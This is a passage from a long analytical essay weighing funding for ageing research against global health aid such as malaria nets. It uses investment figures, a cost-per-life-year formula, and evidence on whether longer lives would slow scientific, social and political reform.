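Private investors put in much more, though the total depends on which companies count. The trade publisher Longevity.Technology gives $3.82 billion for 2023 and $8.49 billion for 2024 in *Longevity Investment More Than Doubled to $8.5bn in 2024* (2025). The 2024 figure includes $200 million for a smart ring maker. The publisher's *Longevity biotech investment 2026* (2026) gives $5.72 billion for 2025 and $3.74 billion for the first three months of 2026, about $1.5 billion of it from a single deal. By these figures, investment from 2023 to 2025 totals $18 billion. Yet Nathan Cheng, co-founder of the longevity event Vitalist Bay, told its audience in 2025 that some eighty longevity start-ups had attracted only $10 billion to $15 billion in total.

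Health aid is larger but shrinking. The OECD's *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) puts direct health aid from the governments of rich countries at $17.6 billion in 2024 and projects a fall of 29 to 46 percent by 2026, which would return it to its 2008 level. Funding is falling by 60 percent for malaria control and by 57 percent for tuberculosis.

Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) reports a smaller decline, of 12 percent in 2025 and another 5 percent in 2026, partly because its figures also include foundations and development banks. The Gates Foundation, for example, gave 4 percent more in 2026. Governments in 49 of Africa's 54 countries have raised their own health spending, but total health spending per person in low-income countries still fell by about 3 percent a year between 2024 and 2026.

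Estimates of the resulting deaths vary widely. Kenny and Sandefur (2025), in *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, calculate that the fall in American aid payments may have caused between 500,000 and a million deaths. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), a study in The Lancet Global Health, covers a longer period and more donors. It projects 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if aid keeps declining at its current pace and 22.6 million if the cuts are severe. Such projections depend on how much of the lost money poor countries will replace, which nobody yet knows. But even if the lowest estimate is right, aid can still save many lives.

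### Whether ageing research takes money from aid

These budgets show no sign that ageing research has drawn on money meant for aid. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), almost all National Institutes of Health funding comes from the annual spending act for labour, health and education. Foreign aid comes from a different bill. Early in 2026, members of Congress proposed $50 billion of foreign assistance, including $9.4 billion for global health, according to Think Global Health's *One year post USAID global health funding stuck in limbo*. In 2025 Congress kept National Institutes of Health funding at roughly the previous year's level while the administration cut aid, so the savings did not go to medical research.

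Many donor governments have instead justified their aid cuts by the need to spend more on their armed forces. Liang and Tian (2026) examine this reason in *Rising Military Spending in the Context of Falling Development Assistance*, with case studies of Germany and the United Kingdom, and find that the savings from aid are small beside the planned increases in military spending. If aid now competes with military spending, a cut to ageing research would be unlikely to send any money to malaria clinics.

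The sums also differ in scale. The White House's budget request for 2027 includes $25 million for research on biomarkers of ageing, measurable signs such as chemicals in the blood, according to AFAR's *President's FY2027 Budget request includes $25 million for NIA to support Biomarkers*. American health aid fell by $668 million in 2026. If Congress closed the Division of Aging Biology and gave its $346 million to global health, the money would replace 4 to 7 percent of the shortfall the OECD projects.

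If the division didn't get its $346 million, the money would therefore probably go to other medical research, most likely on cancer or dementia. Most people with those diseases are old as well, so the diversion objection is weak against this kind of spending.

It is much stronger against a donor who can give to anyone. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supports scientific research as well as global health. In 2026 it raised its allocation for programmes recommended by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion. It could have spent the extra $825 million on ageing research, but it would have needed a reason to think that was the better choice.

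### The longevity dividend

The usual reason starts with the economic value of slower ageing. In 2006 the demographer Jay Olshansky and three colleagues published *In Pursuit of the Longevity Dividend*, which gave the idea its name. They proposed that scientists aim to delay all the diseases of ageing by about seven years. An adult's risk of death roughly doubles every seven years, so the delay would halve it at every age, and a 60-year-old would be as healthy as a 53-year-old is today. They expected older people to work and save for longer and to need less care. They asked Congress for $3 billion a year, which was about 1 percent of the cost of Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, at the time and is nearly nine times what the Division of Aging Biology gets now.

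Olshansky and his colleagues argued from a general pattern of mortality, but Goldman, Cutler and colleagues (2013) modelled the economy in *Substantial Health and Economic Returns from Delayed Aging May Warrant a New Focus for Medical Research*. They used a computer simulation of older Americans in which each person develops diseases, becomes disabled and dies at rates that depend on their earlier health. They compared a future in which medicine makes good progress against cancer or heart disease with one in which ageing itself slows down.

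In the simulation, slower ageing added 2.2 years to life expectancy, and people spent most of that time in good health. Progress against a single disease did less, because a patient who avoids a heart attack may soon die of cancer. The economists valued each quality-adjusted life-year at $100,000, which gave the total of $7.1 trillion over fifty years.

Goldman and colleagues also found that slower ageing would greatly increase government spending, mainly because people would draw pensions for longer. The government could balance the budget by raising the eligibility ages for pensions and Medicare. So the $7.1 trillion measures what the extra years are worth to the people who live them, not extra money for the Treasury. A government that expected to pay for research out of savings on health care could be disappointed.

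Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021) reached much larger figures in *The Economic Value of Targeting Aging*. They valued life by what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 to accept an added one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they want $10 million, and one of them will probably die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. Using figures of this kind, the three calculated that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and adding ten years would be worth $367 trillion.

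These sums are so large partly because health and long life raise each other's value. An extra decade is worth more to a person who can still walk and think clearly, and good health at 70 is worth more to someone who expects to reach 95. Scott and his colleagues concluded that each success against ageing would make the next one more valuable.

Campaigners have more recently stressed the cost of doing nothing. According to Freethink, the United States spends about 10 percent of its national income on controlling chronic and largely age-related disease. Longevity.Technology gives a higher figure of 85 percent of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, or about 15 percent of national income. Both figures overstate the possible savings, because slower ageing would delay much of this spending without removing it. A person whose heart disease begins at 77 instead of 70 still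 needs treatment.

### Why a large prize doesn't make a good purchase

All of these estimates assume that ageing has already slowed and calculate what that would be worth. They don't show how much research it would take to slow ageing, or whether any amount would be enough. A cure for a disease can be worth trillions even if an extra billion for research on it achieves nothing.

Cheng told his audience that American public health programmes may spend over a trillion dollars a year on Alzheimer's disease by 2050, so a cure would be extremely valuable. Congress responded to forecasts like this by raising federal research on dementia about sixfold after 2015, to well over $3 billion a year. The best current drugs modestly slow the decline in its early stages. The extra money may yet lead to something better, but the value of a cure did not determine how quickly scientists could find one.

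A supporter can reply that if one more year of life expectancy is worth $38 trillion to Americans, a $10 billion programme need only raise the chance of gaining that year by one in 3,800 to pay for itself. That is correct, but nobody can measure such a small change in the odds. The same reasoning would also justify spending $10 billion on research into cancer, depression or back pain.

Paying for itself is a low standard in any case. GiveWell estimates that malaria nets save a life for about $5,500. If the person saved lives another 55 years, and each year is worth $100,000, as Goldman and colleagues assumed for Americans, the benefit is $5.5 million, or $1,000 for each dollar spent. Economists often get a much lower figure for nets because they value a year of life by what people can pay for it, and a Congolese farmer can pay very little. A donor who thinks the farmer's year matters as much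 as an American's should set these dollar values aside and compare the cost of adding a year to anyone's life.

### What it costs to save a life with nets

GiveWell (2021), in a guide last updated in November 2025, puts the average cost of saving a life with malaria nets at $5,500, based on the grants it directed from 2022 to 2024. Its figures for the other programmes it lists are $4,500 for incentives for parents to vaccinate their children, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine and $3,500 for vitamin A supplements.

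A net costs about $6, so GiveWell's estimate implies that charities must hand out more than 900 nets to prevent one death. Most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it. GiveWell also tries to allow for nets that governments or other donors would have bought anyway.

This allowance matters in GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, which describes a $276 million grant, most of it from Coefficient Giving, to help supply 92 million nets to the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. On the grant's page, *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026), GiveWell estimates that 8.4 percent of Congolese children die before they are five and that malaria contributes to about 56 percent of those deaths. It expects the nets to prevent about 67,000 deaths, although it thinks half of the nets would have reached households without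 the grant.

Dividing $276 million by 67,000 gives about $4,100 per death prevented, but this leaves out money from other funders. GiveWell's *Footnotes for "Our Largest Grant To Date"* explains that the grant pays for only about 30 percent of the cost of distribution and that the Global Fund should pay most of the rest. The nets also wear out after 18 to 24 months in the Congo, while most countries replace them every three years.

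Saving one more life may cost more than the average. GiveWell gives an invented example in which the Against Malaria Foundation, the charity that supplies the Congolese nets, works in Nigeria. It spends its first $1 million where malaria is worst and saves a life for every $5,000. Its next $2 million goes to safer areas, where saving a life costs $8,000, so later donations save fewer lives per dollar. The cuts in malaria funding push the cost of saving another life down, because they leave some of the most dangerous areas without enough nets.

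GiveWell (2026) calls its figures "extremely rough" and uses them mainly to find large differences between programmes. A donor should compare ageing research with other programmes in the same way. If ageing research seemed to cost $80 for each year of life and nets $100, the difference would be too small to rely on, but a difference between $100 and $4,000 would be hard to ignore.

### How effective altruists have compared the two

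Effective altruists have tried to calculate comparable figures for ageing research. The metformin estimate of 24 cents per life saved included only the $60 million cost of the trials. If the drug cost five cents a day, a billion people would spend about $18 billion a year on it, three hundred times the cost of the trials.

Emanuele Ascani's *A General Framework for Evaluating Aging Research* (2019) centres its calculation on the date of longevity escape velocity, when people would stop dying of ageing. On this approach, research does good mainly by bringing that date forward, and each day gained saves about 100,000 people. The estimated benefit is enormous because each of those people might live for centuries, but it depends almost entirely on a date that nobody can predict and on whether escape velocity will be reached at all.

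GiveWell, by contrast, starts from programmes that researchers have already tested, often in randomised trials, and adjusts the results for local conditions. This method suits bed nets much better than research, because nobody can run a trial to find out how much sooner a discovery would come with more funding. A low ranking for ageing research might therefore reflect a lack of evidence more than a lack of promise. But a donor who funds research still has to guess the missing numbers, and it is better to do so openly.

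### A formula for ageing research

The calculation needs only four numbers:

cost per life-year = C / (p × T × B)

C is the cost of the programme and p is its chance of success. T is the number of years sooner that a treatment arrives because of the programme, and B is the number of life-years that people gain for each year the treatment is in use.

T is included because a discovery has lasting benefits, but somebody else would probably have made it later. If a programme produces a drug in 2040 that would otherwise have arrived in 2045, it deserves credit for only five years of use. GiveWell makes a similar correction when it gives its donors credit for only half of the Congolese nets.

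Suppose a programme costs $10 billion and leads to a drug that gives 50 million people a year one extra year of life each. C is $10 billion and B is 50 million, so the cost of a life-year is $200 / (p × T). With a one in ten chance of bringing the drug forward by five years, p × T is 0.5 and the cost is $400.

Nets cost about $100 per year of life, which is $5,500 divided by 55 years. If saving a life in a safer area costs $8,000, GiveWell's illustrative figure, this rises to about $145. To match the lower figure, the programme needs p × T to equal 2, which could mean a 40 percent chance of speeding up the drug by five years or a 10 percent chance of speeding it up by twenty.

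The next table changes one or two of the inputs at a time:

| Change from the starting case (C = $10 billion, p = 10%, T = 5 years, B = 50 million) | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| No change | $400 |
| Chance of success is 40 percent | $100 |
| Chance of success is 1 percent | $4,000 |
| Drug arrives 20 years sooner | $100 |
| Drug arrives 1 year sooner | $2,000 |
| Programme costs $100 billion | $4,000 |
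| Drug reaches only rich countries, so B is 10 million | $2,000 |
| Treatment adds 20 years or more to most lives, so B is 1 billion | $20 |
| B is 1 billion, but the chance of success is 0.1 percent | $2,000 |

No one has good evidence for p. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, but a programme could test many. No drug has yet slowed ageing in people. De Grey's forecasts have slipped by years, which is a reason to choose a lower p than enthusiasts would.

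T may be smaller than it seems, because investors are already paying for much of the work. At the 2025 rate, private companies raise $10 billion in less than two years, so another $10 billion might only speed up discoveries they would soon have made. But Cheng says most of the private money has gone to partial reprogramming, which rejuvenates cells without turning them back into stem cells, while DNA repair and the material between cells have received almost nothing. T would probably be larger if public money went to these neglected fields.

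Of the formula's inputs, campaigners most want to raise the cost, C. Steele thinks governments need to spend "tens to low hundreds of billions of dollars" on ageing, and others have asked for 1 percent of national income, which in the United States would be about $300 billion a year. Spending ten times as much makes each life-year cost ten times as much unless it also raises p or T. At $100 billion, the programme could match nets only if p × T reached 20, for example if it were certain to bring the drug forward by twenty years. Larger budgets would probably raise both p and T somewhat, but scientists would fund the most promising ideas first, so the second $10 billion would add less than the first.

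The main disagreement is over the last two rows of the table. If a treatment adds decades to most lives, the programme needs only a 2 percent chance of speeding it up by five years to match nets. De Grey would think 2 percent far too low an estimate, and the signatories of the Dublin Longevity Declaration would probably say the chance can't be known. People who agree about every other number can therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they think a 2 percent chance of radical life extension is a modest estimate or a wildly optimistic one.

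The formula also leaves out two things that count against ageing research. One is the cost of the treatment. At five cents a day, a billion older people would spend about $18 billion a year to gain 50 million years of life, or $365 for each year, excluding the cost of the research. Lower hospital spending would offset some of this, and patients might be willing to pay for the pills themselves, so a donor may reasonably ignore the cost, but a government that pays for both the research and the pills can't. GiveWell's figure for nets already includes the cost of delivering them.

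The formula also leaves out who gets the years, so a year at 85 counts the same as a year at five. A supporter of fair innings who gave the later year half the weight would double every figure in the table and leave the figure for nets almost unchanged. Counting lives instead of years would favour ageing research, since a drug that postpones 50 million deaths by one year would then count as much as saving 50 million children. Few people would accept that, because the drug would delay those deaths by only a year.

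### Paying to find out first

A donor doesn't have to choose between $10 billion and nothing. Suppose experts disagree about a line of research, and there is a one in ten chance that it is promising. If it is, a $10 billion programme would have a 30 percent chance of bringing a drug forward by ten years. Otherwise the chance would be only 2 percent. B is 50 million, as before.

A donor who commits the whole sum at once has an average chance of success of 4.8 percent, and each life-year costs about $417. Another donor first spends $50 million on a preliminary study that shows which case is true, and pays for the full programme only if the result is good. On average, this donor spends $1.05 billion and gains 15 million life-years, at $70 each, which is slightly cheaper than nets.

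The result depends on the study being reliable. If it wrongly reported promise in one in ten hopeless cases, the average cost would rise to about $123 per life-year. Results in mice often fail to carry over to people, so a mouse study alone might be wrong more often than that. A human trial would be more reliable, but it would take many years if the researchers had to wait for subjects to fall ill or die.

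If a blood test could show within two years whether a drug was slowing ageing in people, donors could learn much sooner which programmes deserved billions, and useful drugs would arrive earlier. That is the best argument for the $25 million that the White House has requested for biomarkers. But researchers would first have to prove that people whose test results improve live longer, which would take at least one long trial.

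## From 2014: evidence on whether longer lives help or hinder reform

Calculations of the cost per life-year give a year of life the same value whatever people do with it. Ageing research would do more good than these calculations suggest if people with longer lives took better care of the future, and less if they hindered reform.

The journalist Peter Clarke makes the hopeful case in Merion West's *Why “Longtermism” Needs Anti-Aging Science to Succeed*. Longtermism is the view that we have a duty to consider how our actions affect people in the distant future, who may vastly outnumber everyone alive now. Clarke finds it hard to feel much for strangers in the year 3023. But he argues that if de Grey is right about escape velocity, or wrong by only a decade, some of those people may be us, which gives us a selfish reason to leave the planet in good order. In *The ethics case for longevity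 science*, Han and de Magalhães apply the same reasoning to the climate, arguing that people who lived longer would have to live with damage they can now leave to later generations. Like Godwin, they also expect long lives to help a society keep what it has learned.

Critics expect longer lives to hinder reform. Reason (2003) quotes the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who called life extension "a perfect example of something that is a negative externality", meaning a harm to people who had no part in the decision, like smoke from a factory. Fukuyama argued that each person gains by living longer but society loses, because it depends on younger people replacing older ones. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe made the same point by asking what would have become of civil rights if the generation that fought the American Civil War were still alive.

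### Whether people with more years left plan further ahead

Nobody has lived to 150, so researchers can only study smaller changes in how people see the future. *National Differences in Environmental Concern and Performance Are Predicted by Country Age* (Hershfield, Bang and Weber, 2014) compared countries, using an idea from the astrophysicist Richard Gott. He argued that the best guess at how much longer something will last is how long it has lasted already. When Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He had no reason to think he had come at a special moment, so he gave even odds that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If a quarter of its life had passed, it had 24 years left, and if three quarters had passed, it had a little under three. The Wall fell 20 years after his visit.

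Hershfield and colleagues reasoned that citizens of an old country expect it to last, and so take more care of its future. Among 124 countries, those independent for longer scored better on Yale University's index of environmental performance, which covers areas such as air, water, forests and fisheries. The correlation was 0.33. After the researchers adjusted for national income and the quality of government, a country's age accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in scores.

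They also ran an experiment with 308 Americans. Some saw a timeline that began with the Roman Empire, which made the United States look young, while the others saw one that began with Columbus, which made it look old. Each person said how much of a possible $50 prize they would give to an environmental group. People who had seen the "old" United States offered $13.13 on average, and the others offered $9.84. But the timeline affected the offers only of people who already felt close to future generations. It also had no effect on participants' choices between an immediate problem, such as school funding, and a longer-term one, such as the energy crisis.

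The donations give Clarke some support, because people who expected their country to have a longer future did a little more for it. However, people can expect their country to last a long time without expecting to live longer themselves. If longer lives had the same effect, they would mostly strengthen concern that people already had, whereas Clarke hopes they would give a motive to people who have none.

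Syropoulos, Law and Young (2023), in *National Differences in Age and Future-Oriented Indicators Relate to Environmental Performance*, repeated the comparison with newer data and more countries. Older countries again scored better on the Yale index, but their citizens were no more likely to worry about global warming. A country's age also had no significant link with how long-term its culture is or with its people's willingness to wait for a larger reward, which were supposed to explain the result. The researchers found no link with greenhouse gas emissions either, but they used each country's total emissions, which depend heavily on its size.

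Comparing people of different ages comes closer to testing Clarke's claim, because the young have more years ahead of them. In the Peoples' Climate Vote, a survey of 1.2 million people in 50 countries that the United Nations Development Programme published in 2021, 69 percent of people under 18 called climate change a global emergency, compared with 58 percent of people over 60. Clarke would predict a gap in this direction, but the young also grew up hearing more about climate change, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate the effect of having more years left from the effect of belonging to a later generation.

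Evidence on what people do differs from what they tell pollsters. Wiernik, Dilchert and Ones (2016), in *Age and Employee Green Behaviors*, pooled 22 samples of workers from 11 countries and found that older workers did slightly more for the environment at work than younger ones, although they had fewer years left to benefit. The difference was small, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people care about the environment mainly because they expect to be around.

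There is better evidence that people invest more in themselves when they expect to live longer. Seema Jayachandran and Adriana Lleras-Muney (2009), in *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, studied Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, when deaths in childbirth fell by about 70 percent, adding about a year and a half to the life expectancy of a 15-year-old girl. They compared girls with boys across districts where the danger had fallen by different amounts. Each extra year of life expectancy led girls to get about a ninth of a year more schooling. Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler (2018), in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment in Malawi*, found that people who lived near a clinic offering HIV drugs saved more and spent more on their children's education.

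These studies show that the prospect of dying young discourages planning, but not what an 85-year-old would do with another century of good health. A Sri Lankan girl who stayed at school could expect to earn the money back within about twenty years, and a longer life expectancy mainly made her more likely to live through those years. Benefits that arrive much later may hardly influence anyone. Someone who values money 3 percent less for each year of waiting would treat $1,000 in 50 years as worth about $230 today, and $1,000 in 100 years as worth about $50. Such a person could neglect the next century even if they expected to live to 500.

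People also keep the returns on their own schooling, while everybody shares the benefit of a stable climate. If a driver could prevent $500 of damage by giving up a car, the driver's own share of the benefit, spread over eight billion people, would be far less than a cent, even if a longer life made it ten times larger. Long-lived people would have a selfish reason to vote for a law that made everyone cut emissions, but little selfish reason to cut their own. Han and de Magalhães's argument is therefore more plausible for voters than for consumers.

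Most people already have a stake in the world after their death, because they have children. Clarke says that caring about the distant future has been easier since becoming a parent. In a society that avoided crowding by having very few births, as Davis proposes, people would have a longer future of their own, but many would have no children to worry about. Nobody knows whether expecting to live longer would make people care about the future as much as having children does.

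### Science after a star dies

Fukuyama supported his argument by claiming that death must be useful, since evolution has kept it. The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib, an economics website, that there was almost no progress for the old to obstruct while humans were evolving. Most biologists think ageing probably exists because natural selection has little power over what happens late in life, not because it benefits the species.

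Caplan also pointed out that people with new ideas don't have to wait for their elders to die. If an ageing chief executive won't promote them, they can open a competing firm. This works well where anyone can start an organisation, but less well where the number of places is fixed. A university department with 40 professors who each serve for 40 years has one vacancy a year on average. If they each served for 120 years, it would have one every three years, and a young scientist couldn't easily start another university.

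The physicist Max Planck made a claim about science similar to Fukuyama's, writing that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, a 2019 paper by the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, tested the idea in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used a program that groups articles by topic to divide research into small subfields, then compared subfields that had lost one of these researchers with similar ones whose eminent researcher was still alive.

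After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published about 9 percent more. Within five years, the outsiders' additional papers had fully made up for the decline. These additional papers were also unusually likely to be among the most cited of their year, and most of the growth came from work that did not build on the star's.

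Most of these newcomers came from other areas, and few were the star's old rivals. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had kept them out by controlling grants or journals. It seems that outsiders didn't want to challenge a leading figure in the star's own field. Fewer outsiders came in, even after the death, where the star's collaborators formed a tight group or sat on funding committees.

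This is the best evidence that a long-lived elite could slow new ideas, but the effect is moderate. The total number of papers rose by about 5 percent, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The count also leaves out the dead scientist's own papers, both those already written and those the death prevented, so it overstates the subfield's gain. The newcomers mostly added ideas rather than overturning accepted ones, so their work differs from the revolutions Planck described. Earlier studies found little support for the belief that older scientists are slower to accept a revolutionary theory.

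The outsiders needed the star to be absent, and a star who retired or started again in another subject at 70 might leave the same opening and go on producing good work elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues studied only deaths, so their results can't show whether a change of subject would be enough. But people with long careers ahead of them would have more time for such changes. A death also destroys skills and working relationships, as the fall in collaborators' output shows, and Han and de Magalhães are right that long lives would preserve some of these.

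### Whether people change their minds

Wolpe's example depends on whether voters change their opinions or keep them until they die. In 1972, when the General Social Survey began tracking American opinion, more than 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question. Either many people had changed their minds, or the law's supporters had died and younger people with other views had replaced them.

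In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) looked for a way to tell changed minds from wavering. They used interviews from 2006 to 2014 in which the same people answered the same questions three times, two years apart. People often give a different answer the second time. If they have changed their minds, they should give the new answer again the third time. If they were only wavering, they should go back to the old answer about half the time.

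One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of them had been wavering, about 129 would have repeated the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, seem to have changed their minds for good.

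The two sociologists did the same for 183 questions about politics, religion, race, family and daily habits. They found no sign of lasting change on 75 of them. On most of the others, less than 1 percent of people made a lasting change, and the share never exceeded 5 percent. On several questions, the lasting changes were concentrated among people aged 30 or under, and on a few, such as whether most people can be trusted, there were none after that age.

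Gay rights were the main exception. Answers to all six questions on the subject showed lasting change, probably because it was so prominent in public debate at the time. Opinion on legalising marijuana also changed a lot in the same period, but mostly because younger generations replaced older ones. So many people can change their minds about a moral question, though it seems to take unusually intense public debate.

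Small changes can add up over periods longer than four years. If 1 percent of people changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move by 10 points in twenty years without anyone dying. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used six panel studies that had followed people for much longer, and found that people do change lastingly, depending partly on what happens to them. But these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people.

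As a simple illustration, suppose a new generation reaches voting age every 20 years, each the same size as the last. Suppose also that support for some reform is 10 percentage points higher in each generation than in the one before, and that nobody ever changes their mind.

| Electorate | Generations voting at once | How far average support lags behind the youngest voters |
|---|---|---|
| People vote from 20 and die at 80 | 3 | 10 points |
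| People vote from 20 and die at 160 | 7 | 30 points |
| The same, but each generation is a quarter smaller than the last | 7 | about 41 points |

In the second case the reform wins a majority 40 years later than in the first. If each generation is smaller than the last, as a long-lived society would probably need to avoid crowding, the delay is about 60 years. Longer lives would not stop this reform, but the people who needed it would wait a long time. The delay would be shorter if people changed their minds, and Lersch's results suggest that some would, especially with a hundred more years of experience.

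Han and de Magalhães reply that rigidity comes from poor health, poor education and closed societies, and that treatments for ageing would keep minds flexible. They may be right about learning a language or a new job. But many of the opinions in the General Social Survey had settled by 30, when people are in excellent health. If opinions settle because of experience rather than physical decline, a treatment that kept people biologically 30 for ever would leave them with the opinions they held at 30.

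But Wolpe's example is less clear than it looks, because death removes the people who remember an injustice as well as those who committed it. If everyone who lived through the Civil War were still alive, they would include the four million people the war freed from slavery, the abolitionists, and some two million men who had served in the Union army. Black men voted and held office across the South in the 1870s, before violence and new laws drove them out of politics. If they had all lived, they might have fought for those rights for another century.

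Younger generations also don't always bring improvement. People who have never seen a polio ward sometimes need persuading that vaccines are useful, unlike those who have. Fukuyama's argument assumes that the young will usually be right, because turnover replaces old opinions with whatever the young believe. By the standards most people now hold, the young have been right about race and the rights of women and gay people. But each generation judges by the standards that won, so it would probably approve of whatever change had happened.

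### When a dictator dies

The strongest version of the stagnation objection concerns rulers whom nobody can vote out, because people have often had to wait for them to die. But Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) concluded in *When Dictators Die* that a death in office seldom creates an opening for change. Their summary of the figures in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012.

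| What followed | After a death in office | After any other exit |
|---|---|---|
| The same regime in power a year later | 87 percent | 43 percent |
| The same regime in power five years later | 76 percent | 32 percent |
| A coup in the year the leader left | 6 percent | 32 percent |
| Where the regime fell, a democracy replaced it | 30 percent | 46 percent |

Multiplying these figures gives about a 4 percent chance that a country was a democracy a year after a dictator died in office, and about a 26 percent chance after another kind of exit. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that the people around a dictator who dies in office chose to support him until the end. They keep their privileges by agreeing quickly on a successor. In Uzbekistan in 2016, power passed smoothly from Islam Karimov, who had ruled for 25 years, to his prime minister.

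Defenders of life extension can use these figures to argue that nobody needs dictators to die, since so little changes when they do. But the comparison with coups and revolts isn't quite the right one, because those are attempts to end a regime, and regimes would be expected to end more often after them. The figures also can't show what would have happened if Karimov had lived to 150. Uzbekistan would probably have had the same regime, with him still in power.

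In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) found that democracy was less likely to follow longer authoritarian reigns. Among leaders since the end of the Cold War, democracy followed in 48 percent of cases when the leader left after less than twenty years, and in 24 percent after twenty years or more. They suggest that long-serving rulers weaken the courts, parties and civic groups that a democracy would need. Such rulers may also have been more skilful or ruthless from the start, so the length of their rule may explain only part of the gap. Even so, repression tends to ease within five years of a leader's departure, and it eases most after the longest reigns. Something similar happened in Russia when Khrushchev followed Stalin.

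Death is also the most common way these rulers leave office. Among leaders who had ruled for at least twenty years, had concentrated power in their own hands and were 65 or older, half died in office. Protest was the next most common exit among long-serving rulers, and coups were rare. If rulers stopped ageing, someone would have to remove about half of these men by force or persuasion. Such removals might become more common than they are now, because a deputy who had to wait a hundred years to inherit power would have less reason to be patient than one who expects to inherit it in five. But a country that relied on this would be replacing its rulers through coups instead of waiting for them to die.

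In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, talking about living longer as they walked with Kim Jong Un of North Korea to the viewing platform at a military parade in Beijing. The parade marked 80 years since the end of the Second World War (Global News, 2025). *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*, by Troianovski and Buckley, reports that Xi said people might soon live to 150. Putin, speaking through a translator, said that organ transplants could allow people to achieve "immortality".

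Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) doubts that Putin has the right method, because ageing affects the whole body and a new liver would not help the rest of it. Putin would have to rule until 2102 to be in office at 150. The exchange shows that rulers with no fixed date for leaving office are interested in living longer, but it is not evidence that either man will.

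### Rules in place of death

Han and de Magalhães think a society can renew itself without anyone dying, through term limits, elections and openness to new people. They argue that relying on death for renewal means using it as a policy tool. Democracies already work largely without it. American presidents, for example, must leave office after two elected terms.

But somebody has to enact the rules and keep them. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin had both already escaped their term limits when they met in Beijing. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and in 2020 Russia changed its constitution so that Putin, after twenty years in power, could stay until 2036.

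Term limits have a better overall record than these cases suggest. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie on leaders who reached the end of their last permitted term between 1975 and 2018. About a third tried to get round the limit, and about half of those failed, so roughly one leader in six succeeded. But of thirteen authoritarian leaders who extended their terms between 1992 and 2009, twelve ruled for at least another decade or died in office. A revolt removed the thirteenth, Ben Ali of Tunisia, after seven years. Term limits therefore work fairly well in countries with courts and parties strong enough to enforce them, and fail most often in the countries that now depend on death to remove their leaders.

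Even in a democracy, legislators are more willing to limit other people's time in office than their own. Congress proposed term limits for presidents in 1947, after Franklin Roosevelt had won four elections, and exempted the sitting president. By the mid-1990s, 23 states had limited the terms of their members of Congress, many by popular vote. The Supreme Court struck down these limits in 1995, and Congress has never passed the constitutional amendment needed to restore them. Voters can sometimes impose limits that politicians would not choose, but they need a legal way to do it.

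Retirement rules face a different obstacle, because many people consider them unfair. The United States banned compulsory retirement as age discrimination, for most workers in 1986 and for professors from 1994. Campaigners for longer lives tend to agree with this. Han and de Magalhães look forward to freeing people from expectations based on age, and a rule that everyone must retire at 70 is one. Limiting years in one post instead of age could avoid the problem. A professor might hold a chair for 30 years and then have to compete for another, in a different subject or university, which would also leave the kind of opening that Azoulay and colleagues found after a death.

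No such rule applies to everyone whom death replaces. Term limits change the people in office, but a long-lived electorate with settled opinions could keep electing new politicians with old views. A government could prevent that only by taking the vote away from people over a certain age, which would be a grave injustice. Owners of land, newspapers and companies don't serve terms either, although taxes can reduce what they hold. The reply is convincing for presidents and professors but much weaker for voters.

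Even if old people do hold up good causes, that doesn't make death an acceptable remedy. *Against immortality*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks readers to imagine a button that would shorten everyone's old age by a year. Few people would want a government to have it, even to help those causes. The discussion then imagines that everybody has a button they can press once a year to gain another year of youth, and that one person has a button that disables all the others. Anyone who wouldn't shorten everyone's old age has to explain why disabling the youth buttons would be better.

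This is a good argument against banning life extension for the sake of turnover. It has less force against a donor who funds something else because they think longer lives might slow reform, since that donor isn't stopping anyone from living longer. A modest treatment gives the donor little to worry about, because adding three healthy years to the average life would hardly change how long anyone governs or votes. If people lived to 160, the delays in the table would do real harm to those waiting for justice.

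Legislators have less to lose from term limits now than they would if people lived much longer. A 30-year limit would affect few of today's members, because few serve that long. If they expected to live to 160, the same limit would rule out most of their possible years in office, and they would have a strong reason to vote against it. Campaigners who rely on institutions to remove people from power when death no longer does should therefore want the limits in force before any treatment arrives. For this reform, at least, ending ageing should not come first.

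## From 2023: campaigns to make ageing the first political priority

In the spring of 2023, about 200 people spent two months in a temporary community called Zuzalu, at a resort in Montenegro. Many worked in cryptocurrency or ageing research. Two groups there tried to turn the claim that ageing should be the first political priority into a programme for governments.

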